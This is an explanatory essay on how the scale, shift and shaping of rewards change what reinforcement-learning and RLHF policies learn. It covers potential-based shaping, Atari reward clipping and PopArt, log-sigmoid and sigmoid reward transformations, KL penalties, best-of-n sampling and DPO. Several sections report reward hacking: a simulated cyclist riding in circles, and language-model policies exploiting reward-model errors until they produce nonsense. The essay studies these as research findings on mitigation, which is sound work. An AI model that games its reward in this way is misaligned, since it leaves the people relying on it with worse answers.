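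Imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's behaviour, has a form of this problem called *survival bias*. In one family of methods, a classifier estimates the probability *D* that a step came from the expert, and the learner's reward is a function of *D*. In 2018 Ilya Kostrikov and co-authors showed that common choices of this function favour long or short attempts regardless of how well the learner copies the expert. The reward −log(1 − *D*) is always positive, so the learner gains by prolonging the attempt. If the classifier is completely unsure and *D* is always 0.5, each step earns 0.69, and surviving for 100 steps earns 69. The reward log *D* is always negative, so the learner gains by ending the attempt quickly.

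The bias arises because training code usually gives an attempt zero reward for every step after it finishes. Kostrikov and co-authors removed this default and learned a reward for the finished state too. This can correct the bias. In the example of A and B, if A also receives −1 for each of the three steps after it finishes, its total is 5 and B's is 7, so B again has the higher total.

### Potential-based shaping

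In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions to a step-by-step reward leave the best policies unchanged in every environment. A developer first chooses a *potential* Φ, which gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close the system is to its goal. A move from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1, the starting state has a potential of 2, and the finished state has a potential of 0. One route passes through a state with potential 6, so its extra rewards are 4 and −6. A longer route passes through states with potentials 3, 5 and 9, so its extra rewards are 1, 2, 4 and −9. The extra rewards total −2 on both routes. The intermediate potentials cancel, so the total on every route is minus the potential of the starting state. The result also holds when γ is below 1.

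Developers use shaping to speed up learning by rewarding progress early. Shaping that isn't based on a potential can teach the wrong behavior. In one experiment that Ng, Harada and Russell discussed, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving toward a goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. With a potential-based reward, the penalty for riding away would equal the reward for riding back.

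Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any addition without this form makes the wrong policy optimal in some environment. In a discounted task that never ends, adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step has this form, with every state's potential equal to −*c*/(1 − γ). In a task that ends, the terminal state needs a potential of 0, so the last step must add *c*/(1 − γ) instead of *c*. An ordinary per-step constant adds only *c* on the last step, so it can change the best policy.

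### Rewards for segments and tokens

The length of a response matters in the same way when developers reward its parts. Yin and colleagues split responses into segments, starting a new one wherever the next token is hard to predict. Their reward model scores each segment, and PPO trains the policy to maximise the sum of these scores, minus a penalty for diverging from the reference policy.

The reward model learns segment scores from human comparisons of complete responses, using the *average* score of each response's segments. Adding a constant to every segment's score changes both averages equally, so the comparisons don't determine the constant. But policy training maximises the *sum*, where the constant counts once per segment. Suppose a short answer has 4 segments averaging 1, and a long answer has 10 segments averaging 0.5. The short answer has the higher average, but the sums are 4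 and 5, so the policy learns to give the long one. Subtracting 0.5 from every segment's score leaves the predicted human choices unchanged but makes the sums 2 and 0, so the policy learns to give the short answer instead.

Standardising with one mean for all segments fixes this constant, but Yin and colleagues found another difficulty. Responses often open with a greeting or similar phrase, which tends to score low because it contains little information. Suppose a greeting scores −0.5, and segments overall have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The greeting's standardised score is −0.9, so training discourages it, producing what they call an "impolite LM". If openings have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the greeting scores 0.2 when standardised against other openings.

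Their normaliser makes this kind of comparison at every position. They sampled 60,000 items from a preference dataset and recorded each segment's position as a fraction *p* of the way through its response. They fitted the mean and standard deviation of the scores as linear functions of log *p*. During training, they normalise each segment's score by subtracting the fitted mean for its position and dividing by the fitted standard deviation.

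The comparison of this method with simpler ones used Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Before this training, the model had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, and its responses averaged 1,473 characters.

| Normaliser | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 29.9% | 2,446 |
| One mean and standard deviation for all segments | 17.3% | 31.3% | 2,420 |
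| Mean and standard deviation of final segments | 20.3% | 29.2% | 2,551 |
| Position-aware | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |

The position-aware method has a large lead on AlpacaEval 2, which supports the claim that the reference figures should match the thing being scored. The result is weaker evidence about the effect of adding a constant, because the normaliser changes the zero and the unit together, by amounts that vary with position. The first two rows come closest to testing a uniform shift, and their response lengths hardly differ. However, the shift may have been small, since the comparison doesn't include the size of the subtracted mean.

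Dividing a segment's reward among its tokens raises the same issue. If a segment of 10 tokens is worth −2, giving each token −0.2 preserves the total, while giving each token −2 makes the total −20. When Yin and colleagues gave every token the full segment reward, the average response shrank from 2,257 to 1,795 characters. Their explanation is that long responses usually contain a few very negative segments, and repeating the reward makes those penalties larger.

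The largest change in length came when Yin and colleagues scored each segment with an ordinary reward model, trained on complete responses. The average response fell to 691 characters, less than half the length before training, and the length-adjusted win rate fell to 14.4 per cent. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason. It reports that the scores such models give partway through a response are almost always negative before the end marker. In one example, the score was −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end. If Yin's model behaved similarly, and the normaliser didn't correct for it, each extra segment would have lowered the total and the policy would have gained by stopping early, which is the reverse of survival bias.

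One way to use these partial scores without rewarding brevity, based on potential-based shaping, is to reward each token by the change in score that it causes. In Huang's example, the rewards for the tokens after the first would total 0.65 − (−4.87) = 5.52, however many tokens there were. If γ is 1, responses to the same prompt would then rank in the same order as under the reward model's final score.

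## Clipping and bending the scale

Standardising a reward preserves the ratios between differences in reward. Developers change these ratios when they clip rewards at a maximum, take logarithms, or pass scores through an S-shaped curve. A curve that always rises keeps individual responses in the same order, but it changes how much a gain on one prompt offsets a loss on another.

A policy with unlimited capacity and training time would give the best answer to every prompt, and the curve wouldn't matter. In practice, one network answers all the prompts, training stops after a limited number of updates, and a penalty restricts how far the policy can move. Suppose a policy scores 0 on each of two prompts, and these limits allow it to become either policy A, which scores 4 and 0, or policy B, which scores 1.5 on both. The table compares them on the raw scale and after a log-sigmoid, log σ(*r*),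 which rises towards zero as the score grows.

| Scale | Policy A | Policy B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | B's rival, A |
| Sum of log σ(*r*) | −0.02 − 0.69 = −0.71 | −0.20 − 0.20 = −0.40 | B |

On the log-sigmoid scale, the step from 0 to 1.5 is worth 0.49, and the longer step from 1.5 to 4 just 0.18. The same reversal occurs if the two scores are equally likely results of one uncertain action.

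### Reward clipping in Atari games

In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play many Atari 2600 video games with the same training settings. The games award points on very different scales, and larger rewards produce larger training updates, so a learning rate that suits one game can fail on another. DQN's designers therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, while eating a pellet earns 25, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016). After clipping, both are worth 1. If an agent can catch one 1,600-point ghost or eat three pellets in the same time, the game's score favours the ghost by 1,600 to 75, but the clipped reward favours the pellets by 3 to 1. When no reward is negative and every nonzero reward is at least 1, clipping makes the agent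 maximise how often it scores instead of how much. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clipping as a handcrafted objective that simplifies learning but differs from the one used to evaluate the agent.

Van Hasselt's team replaced clipping with PopArt, which standardises the values the network learns to predict. It tracks their mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and adjusts the network's last layer whenever either changes, so the predictions in game points stay the same. For example, a standardised prediction of 1 means 150 points when *m* is 100 and *s* is 50. If *m* rises to 200 and *s* to 100, PopArt changes the prediction to −0.5, which still means 150 points. This rescaling keeps updates to a manageable size, and because it is a positive affine change, the agent still pursues the game's score.

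With PopArt, the agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. It did much better than the agent trained with clipped rewards on Centipede and Gopher, and on Frostbite it went from below half the human level to near it, but it did worse on Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which earned more points in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute PopArt's lower score there partly to discounting, which made both agents consider only about the next dozen seconds. Across 57 games, PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points in its favour and a mean difference of 34.

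Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one network to play all 57 games. They scored each game so that random play gets 0 per cent and a human player 100 per cent:

| Agent | Median score, clipped rewards | Median score, unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Removing the clipping ruined learning without PopArt but made little difference to the median with it, even though the clipped and unclipped versions had different objectives. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that in many Atari games, collecting many rewards of any size is a good way to score.

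*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that compressing the predicted values later became the dominant method for unclipped Atari rewards, and that the leading agent Agent57 used it. The compression is close to a square root for large values. A ghost still gets a higher value than a pellet, but when an action's result is uncertain, the network learns the average of the compressed results. The agent can therefore choose a certain 10 over an even chance of 25 or 0, as in the earlier square-root example.

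### The log-sigmoid-centred transformation

Atari games at least have an official score. Reward models for chatbots don't, which leaves more room to argue that their scale needs bending. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a particular curve from a definition of a good response. A response is good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response for the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is

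P(good) = σ(*r* − *r*_ref),

where *r*_ref is the reference response's reward. Wang's team then asks for a policy that produces what the reference policy would produce if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, each response's probability should be proportional to π_ref × P(good), or π_ref × P(good)^(1/β) if developers want to adjust the strength of the effect. Training on a reward *u* with KL coefficient β leads, at its optimum, to probabilities proportional to π_ref × exp(*u*/β). The two expressions match when

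*u* = log P(good) = log σ(*r* − *r*_ref).

This curve is almost a straight line with a slope of 1 far below the reference. Its slope falls to 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 three units above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. With β at 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01.

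Each prompt needs its own reference reward, because adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the predicted choices unchanged but can change which policy ranks higher after a curve is applied. In the example of policies A and B, subtracting 3 from every score on the first prompt changes A's scores to 1 and 0 and B's to −1.5 and 1.5. Without centring, the log-sigmoid sums are then −1.01 for A and −1.90 for B, so A wins again. Subtracting each prompt's reference reward removes the constant and restores B's lead.

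The reference also sets the point where improvement starts to count for less. If it's too high, the curve is nearly straight over the scores that matter and has little effect. If it's too low, improving a mediocre answer adds little reward. For helpfulness, Wang's team sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and set the reference to an estimate of the 85th percentile of their rewards. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

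The sum of several transformed rewards is also the log-probability that a response is good on every property, provided the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. This is because adding logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one response is good with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Each response's raw rewards, measured from the references, add up to 4.39. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum is higher for the first response, which does well on both properties.

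This ranking holds however the two judgements depend on each other, but a ranking based on closer products may not. For example, an option with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 has a product of 0.49, so it ranks above one with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, whose product is 0.475. If the judgements overlap as little as possible, the true chances of being good on both are 0.40 and 0.45, and the second option ranks higher.

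Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained policies with many values of β and compared them at similar distances from the starting model. Policies trained on the transformed reward won more often at every distance, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted language model. They also relied less on shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. As expected, centring alone made no difference. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the raw reward.

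For the combined rewards, a response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards. The gain appeared even when the response was picked as the best of several samples, a method that should exploit the reward model's errors only slightly. This supports interpreting the sum as "good on every property", but the test also measures exactly what the transformation is designed to achieve. A developer who would accept slightly less harmlessness for much more helpfulness might have judged the same responses differently.

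### The Inada-inspired transformation

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) bases its reward curve on the Inada conditions from economics, which describe how much utility a person gets from a good such as bread. More bread always adds utility, but each extra loaf adds less than the last, and the added utility shrinks towards zero as consumption grows. As consumption falls towards zero, the marginal utility of bread rises without limit.

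Their transformation has a threshold τ for a satisfactory score. In the version they selected, a reward *r* becomes

- ln(*r* − τ + 1) above the threshold
- 2(*r* − τ) at or below it.

They set τ to 0 and applied the transformation only to the harmlessness score. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 on both. Both raw sums are 2. After the transformation, the first response totals 4 − 4 = 0 and the second totals 1 + 0.69 = 1.69.

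The curve has the diminishing returns of the Inada conditions but not their unlimited marginal value near zero, since its slope below the threshold is always 2. Its fixed threshold is also hard to justify when the zero point of the reward can be set separately for each prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a threshold chosen by experiment more principled than one that depends on the prompt. In Wang's experiment, however, the uncentred log-sigmoid failed, which suggests that the threshold should depend on the prompt, although the two studies used different curves and models.

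They trained Gemma 2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, and had a language model compare its answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons and 52 per cent of the helpfulness ones. More than half the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so it won outright on about 34 per cent of prompts and lost on 11. They then removed one part of the curve at a time. In these results a tie counts as half a win, so 0.50 means no change from the plain sum:

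| Slope below the threshold | Shape above it | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Logarithm | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 1 | Logarithm | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 2 | Straight line | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Replacing the logarithm with a straight line reduced harmlessness slightly and increased helpfulness by more, so diminishing returns contributed less than the steeper penalty for bad scores. The second row is puzzling because flattening the good harmlessness scores should give helpfulness more influence, yet that model became evasive and much less helpful. Variability in training may explain this as much as the shape of the curve does.

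### Sigmoid rewards and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy earns high rewards by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. To reduce this, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes Preference as Reward (PAR), which uses σ(*r* − *r*_ref) as the reward. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a response beats the reference. It lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest where *r* equals *r*_ref, and flattens in both directions, whereas the log-sigmoid flattens only at the top.

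They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared its answers on AlpacaEval 2 with those of the model before reward training, so 50 per cent means no change:

| Reward used in training | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of a running mean | 0% |
| Rescaled to 0–1 with a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
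| Log-sigmoid-centred | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Policies trained on the raw reward eventually produced nonsense. For example, one responded to a request for presentation slides about chip design in aerospace with a meaningless string of technical and decorative words.

Bending the scale accounts for only part of the improvement. Min-max rescaling came close to PAR, though at any given moment it is a positive affine change, which doesn't bend the scale. It makes the reward small relative to the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which probably explains some of its success, since raising that penalty also reduced hacking. PAR's advantage grew during a second pass through the data, when its win rate held up but min-max rescaling's fell. Clipping may have failed because its limits rose with the average reward, whereas a fixed ceiling helped.

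The log-sigmoid's poor result shows that it can't be relied on to prevent hacking in every set-up. The result doesn't directly contradict Wang's finding, because Fu and colleagues compared the methods at a single KL coefficient, while Wang's team tried many.

Fu's team attributes much of PAR's benefit to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards and that can become unstable when rewards are very large. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. On one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO scored slightly higher with the raw reward than with PAR, at about 84 per cent against 81. The team also found that PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint reached during training. Its main benefit was to keep performance high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training before performance fell.

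Applying an increasing function to the reward cannot correct the reward model's ranking, but it can weaken the incentive to produce a nonsensical response that scores highest. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) adds that each extra shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

### Correcting the scale or adding a value judgement

Part of the argument for these methods is that the raw scale never measured value. On a Bradley–Terry scale, improving a response's win rate against the reference from 99 to 99.9 per cent counts as much as improving it from 50 to 91 per cent, but few people would consider those gains equal. Wang's team therefore warns that Bradley–Terry rewards aren't automatically utilities. Very high scores may also mean less than they appear to. Fu's team found that the reward model's predicted win rates matched a separate AI judge's verdicts up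 to about 80 per cent, but became less reliable above that.

But these facts don't determine how to bend the scale. PAR and the log-sigmoid start from the same probability of beating a reference. Maximising the average of that probability gives PAR, while maximising the average of its logarithm gives the log-sigmoid, which puts much more weight on very bad answers. Suppose two prompts score −4 and 0, measured from their references. Policy C raises the first score to −2, and policy D raises the second to 1. The table shows which policy wins in this choice and in the earlier one between A and B, with the threshold of the Inada-inspired curve at 0 and the curve applied to both prompts:

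| Scale | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | A (4 to 3) | C (−2 to −3) |
| Log-sigmoid | B (−0.40 to −0.71) | C (−2.82 to −4.33) |
| Inada-inspired | B (1.83 to 1.61) | C (−4 to −7.31) |
| Sigmoid, as in PAR | B (1.64 to 1.48) | D (0.75 to 0.62) |
| Clipped to between −1 and 1 | B (2 to 1) | D (0 to −1) |

All four transformations reward the even improvement more than the lopsided one. They differ on whether improving a terrible answer or a mediocre one earns more reward, so developers who choose between them are deciding how much bad answers matter.

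Choosing a scale with diminishing returns also involves a judgement about what is at stake. On the log-sigmoid scale, raising a win rate from 50 to 60 per cent is worth about 20 times as much as raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent. That seems sensible for the tone of an email. But if the 1 per cent of comparisons still lost involve a dangerous drug dose, eliminating nine tenths of those losses may be worth more.

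The experiments give good evidence that training hard on raw scores can produce worse answers, and that limiting the incentive to get high scores can help. This supports bending the scale as a safeguard against the reward model's errors. The experiments are much weaker evidence that any curve matches what people value, because they evaluate policies mainly by win rates. A win counts the same whether the better answer is slightly or vastly better, so win rates already include a form of diminishing returns.

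A more direct test could use the amounts people would pay for improvements, like those Whitfill and Slocum collected. If people would pay little to improve answers that already beat the reference, that would support flattening the top of the scale. If they would pay a lot for improvements on medical prompts but little on others, no single curve would fit all prompts. These amounts still wouldn't show whether a developer should maximise the average value of answers or give extra protection against the worst ones.

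## Training with a penalty: how the unit of reward sets how far the policy moves

Changing the unit of reward, which multiplies every reward by the same positive constant, can also change what a trained policy does, because it changes how much the reward counts relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the policy's own responses. It equals zero when the two policies are identical. If the policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives 10 per cent of the time, it equals ln 10, or 2.30. Training then maximises

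E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

### The best policy under the penalty

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the policy that maximises this objective. Take a single prompt, and write π(*y*) for the probability of response *y*. These probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds a term μ(Σπ(*y*) − 1) to the objective, where μ is a Lagrange multiplier that enforces the constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) is zero:

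*r*(*y*) − β(log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + 1) + μ = 0.

The terms β and μ are the same for every response. Solving for π(*y*) therefore gives

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)/*Z*(*x*).

Here *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and then renormalises.

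Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and *Z*(*x*) by the same factor. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Direct Preference Optimization* for any constant that depends only on the prompt. Multiplying every reward by *c*, however, has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by *c*, because reward enters the formula only through *r*/β.

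Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the optimum as a weighted geometric average of two distributions. One is the reference policy, with weight 1, and the other gives each response a probability proportional to exp(*r*), with weight 1/β. Tripling the reward is like tripling the second weight. (They show that GRPO has a different optimum.)

### Tripling the reward

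Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent. B's reward is 1 higher than A's, and β is 1. The odds of B start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by *e*, which raises B's share to 23.2 per cent. If developers triple both rewards, training multiplies the odds by *e*³, or about 20, and B's share rises to 69.1 per cent.

| Reward multiplied by | Same as a β of | B's share after training | KL divergence |
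|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.2% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 69.1% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

The reward model ranks B above A in every row, but the most frequent answer changes from A to B once the multiplier passes ln 9, or about 2.2. The objective's ranking of whole policies also changes. The penalty is 0.11 for a policy that always gives A and 2.30 for one that always gives B. On the original reward scale, their totals are −0.11 and −1.30, so always giving A scores higher. Tripling the rewards changes the totals to −0.11 and 0.70, so always giving B scores higher.

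*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as β approaches zero, the best policy gives only the highest-reward responses that the reference policy can produce. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

### What a value of β means

A reported β is hard to interpret without knowing the unit of the reward. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024), which trains language models to predict human reading behaviour, tried KL coefficients of 5, 50 and 500. These are far above the usual values in RLHF because the paper's reward was a negative squared error of large magnitude. Razin and colleagues used 0.05 with standardised rewards, but the smaller coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a weaker penalty.

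Experiments show an effect in the direction the formula predicts. Zheng and colleagues tried several weights for the KL penalty and found that smaller weights led to higher rewards and moved the policy further from the original. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured quality with a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. The gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same for every penalty, so a stronger penalty acted like stopping earlier on the same path. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to other training settings.

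A very large ratio of reward to β can also reduce variety. If valid outputs earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, the ideal policy at a tiny β produces only valid outputs, in the same proportions as the reference policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with β = 0.02 on simple policies that choose each token based only on the previous one. Across eight random base models, outputs were valid 99.6 per cent of the time on average, but the policies had collapsed onto a few of them. The simple policy that came closest to the ideal on one measure was valid only 43 per cent of the time. At this β, the 0.566 gain in validity is equivalent to 0.566/0.02, or about 28 units of KL divergence, so the collapsed policy scores higher on the objective.

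Developers can remove the dependence on the unit by fixing the KL divergence instead of β, though they still have to choose its value. Lambert describes research on how best to use a "KL budget", and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target. In the example of A and B, a target of 0.07 gives B about 23 per cent on any scale, because if the reward is tripled, the adjustment triples β as well.

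### One β for prompts with different units

Reward gaps can differ between prompts because annotators agree more on some than on others. In the earlier example, the better answer's reward was 2.94 higher on a spelling prompt and 0.41 higher on a medical prompt. Suppose the reference policy gives the better answer 10 per cent of the time on both. With β = 1, training raises this to 68 per cent on the spelling prompt and 14 per cent on the medical one.

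Even a perfect optimiser barely changes how the policy answers the medical prompt. The policy gives the better medical answer more often than the worse one only if β falls below about 0.18, and at that value it gives the better spelling answer almost every time.

Standardising all rewards with one mean and one standard deviation divides both gaps by the same number, so it can't correct their ratio. It can also turn a harmless constant, added to every score on one prompt, into a change of unit. Suppose each of two prompts has one response scoring 0 and one scoring 1. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.5, so standardising makes each gap 2. If 10 is added to both scores on the second prompt, the standard deviation rises to 5.02 and standardising shrinks each gap to 0.2. If the better responses start with a probability of 10 per cent and β is 1, training raises it to 45 per cent with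 the original scores but only 12 per cent with the shifted ones. Both sets of scores fit the annotators' comparisons equally well.

### When the divisor changes during training

Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation *s* is equivalent to training on the raw reward with a KL coefficient of β*s*. If *s* falls from 1 to 0.5 while β stays at 1, B's share at the optimum rises from 23.2 to 45.1 per cent, even though the reward model and the annotators' verdicts haven't changed.

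*s* is likely to fall late in training, when the policy gives similar responses with similar scores. Dividing by a smaller *s* enlarges the remaining gaps and pushes the policy further towards the responses it already favours. But *s* may rise before it falls. In the example of A and B, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.3 when B's share is 10 per cent, 0.5 at 50 per cent and 0.3 again at 90 per cent, so the effective penalty would tighten and then loosen as B's share grows. Computing the divisor once from a reference set avoids this drift.

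Some researchers weaken the penalty on purpose. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a coefficient of β in the first round of training, β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on. It compared this schedule with reference resets, which keep β fixed but make the latest policy the new reference policy after every round. If every round reaches its optimum, the two methods give the same results. In the example, B's share would rise to 23.2 per cent after the first round, 45.1 per cent after the second and 69.1 per cent after the third with either method.

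In practice the schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the good responses found in the previous round, while the schedule still penalizes distance from the original policy. Two methods with the same optimum can therefore give different results when training stops before reaching it.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

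The spread of rewards affects both how quickly training proceeds and where it ends. Razin and colleagues study *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to the same prompt. If the likely responses all score nearly the same, making one of them more probable hardly changes the expected reward, so training is slow.

Their main theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a chosen amount. This minimum grows with the inverse cube root of the average reward variance under the starting policy. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result covers both the reward used in training and the true reward it stands for, with or without a KL penalty. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

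Multiplying rewards by *c* multiplies their variance by *c*², so differences in raw variance between reward models partly reflect arbitrary units. Razin's team therefore first standardised each model's scores to a total variance of 1, using 5,000 responses from the starting policy, ten for each of 500 prompts. The average variance within prompts is then roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt, which is the part a policy can act on.

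In the main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. They fitted five other reward models to ArmoRM's preferences, with different mixtures of training data. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept its ranking but multiplied the rewards by 0.001 on half the prompts. The table shows four of the seven:

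| Reward used in training | Variance within prompts | Pairs of the policy's own responses ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to the starting policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Fitted only to other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the shrunken model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the fitted models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the gains from the fitted models levelled off and could reverse, because the policy exploited the models' errors.

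After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated negatively with both. However, these figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. In four variants with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation between variance and the rise in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. The evidence that variance predicts gains is therefore stronger for the training reward than for the true reward.

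The shrunken model is also a test of what happens when prompts share one β but have rewards in different units. With β = 0.05, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 485 million at the optimum, while a gap of 0.001 multiplies them by only 1.02. Even endless training would therefore barely change the policy's responses to the shrunken prompts. Shrinking the gap may also affect training speed, which probably mattered more in these short runs, since changing β had no noticeable effect on the trends.

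Razin and colleagues tried to speed up training by multiplying every reward by a large number, but found the same trends as before in preliminary experiments. They point out that rescaling also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. Their optimiser, Adam, may have cancelled much of the change too, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients.

A second set of experiments showed that the best reward model depends on the policy. Of four public reward models, a different one produced the largest gain in true reward for each of three starting models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance in every case and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own responses and never produced the largest gain in true reward.

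### Selection by order alone

Best-of-*n* sampling keeps the highest-scoring of *n* responses, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation leaves its choice unchanged, including those that change the result of training. In the example of A and B, the system returns B whenever at least one of the *n* samples is B, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. B becomes the more frequent answer at *n* = 7, with a share of 52 per cent, whether its reward exceeds A's by 1, 3 or 0.001.

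In best-of-*n* sampling, the number of samples *n*, rather than β, sets how far the policy moves. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the selected response beats a single response from the original policy with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), and that the KL divergence from that policy is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 7 these are 87.5 per cent and 1.09. Neither depends on the reward's unit or on the prompt. The formulas assume so many possible responses that samples almost never coincide. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the divergence formula is in general only an upper bound. With just A and B to choose from, the true divergence at *n* = 7 is 0.56.

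Razin's team proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-*n*. Their shrunken ArmoRM is a poor choice for training, but in best-of-*n* it would select the same responses as the original. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges the method by win rates, which it relates to a response's expected quantile under the learned reward. Best-of-*n* and quantiles both depend only on the order of the rewards, so a change of scale affects neither the method nor this measure of its success. However, best-of-*n* ignores how much better one response is than another, even when the size of the gap is informative.

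### The reward implied by DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO, which needs no separate reward model, from the formula for the best policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(π\*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. DPO therefore fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with β log(π/π_ref) as its *implied reward*. In the example with β = 1, B's share rises from 10 to 23.2 per cent, so B's implied reward is ln 2.32 = 0.84, and A's is ln(0.768/0.9) = −0.16. The gap is 1, as it should be, and the formula also sets the zero point of the implied reward.

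DPO has no separate reward to rescale, but β still determines how far the policy moves. If people choose B over A 73.1 per cent of the time, the implied reward gap is 1. B's share then becomes 23.2 per cent with β = 1, or 99.96 per cent with β = 0.1. If people choose B every time, the fit keeps improving as B's share approaches 100 per cent, whatever β is.

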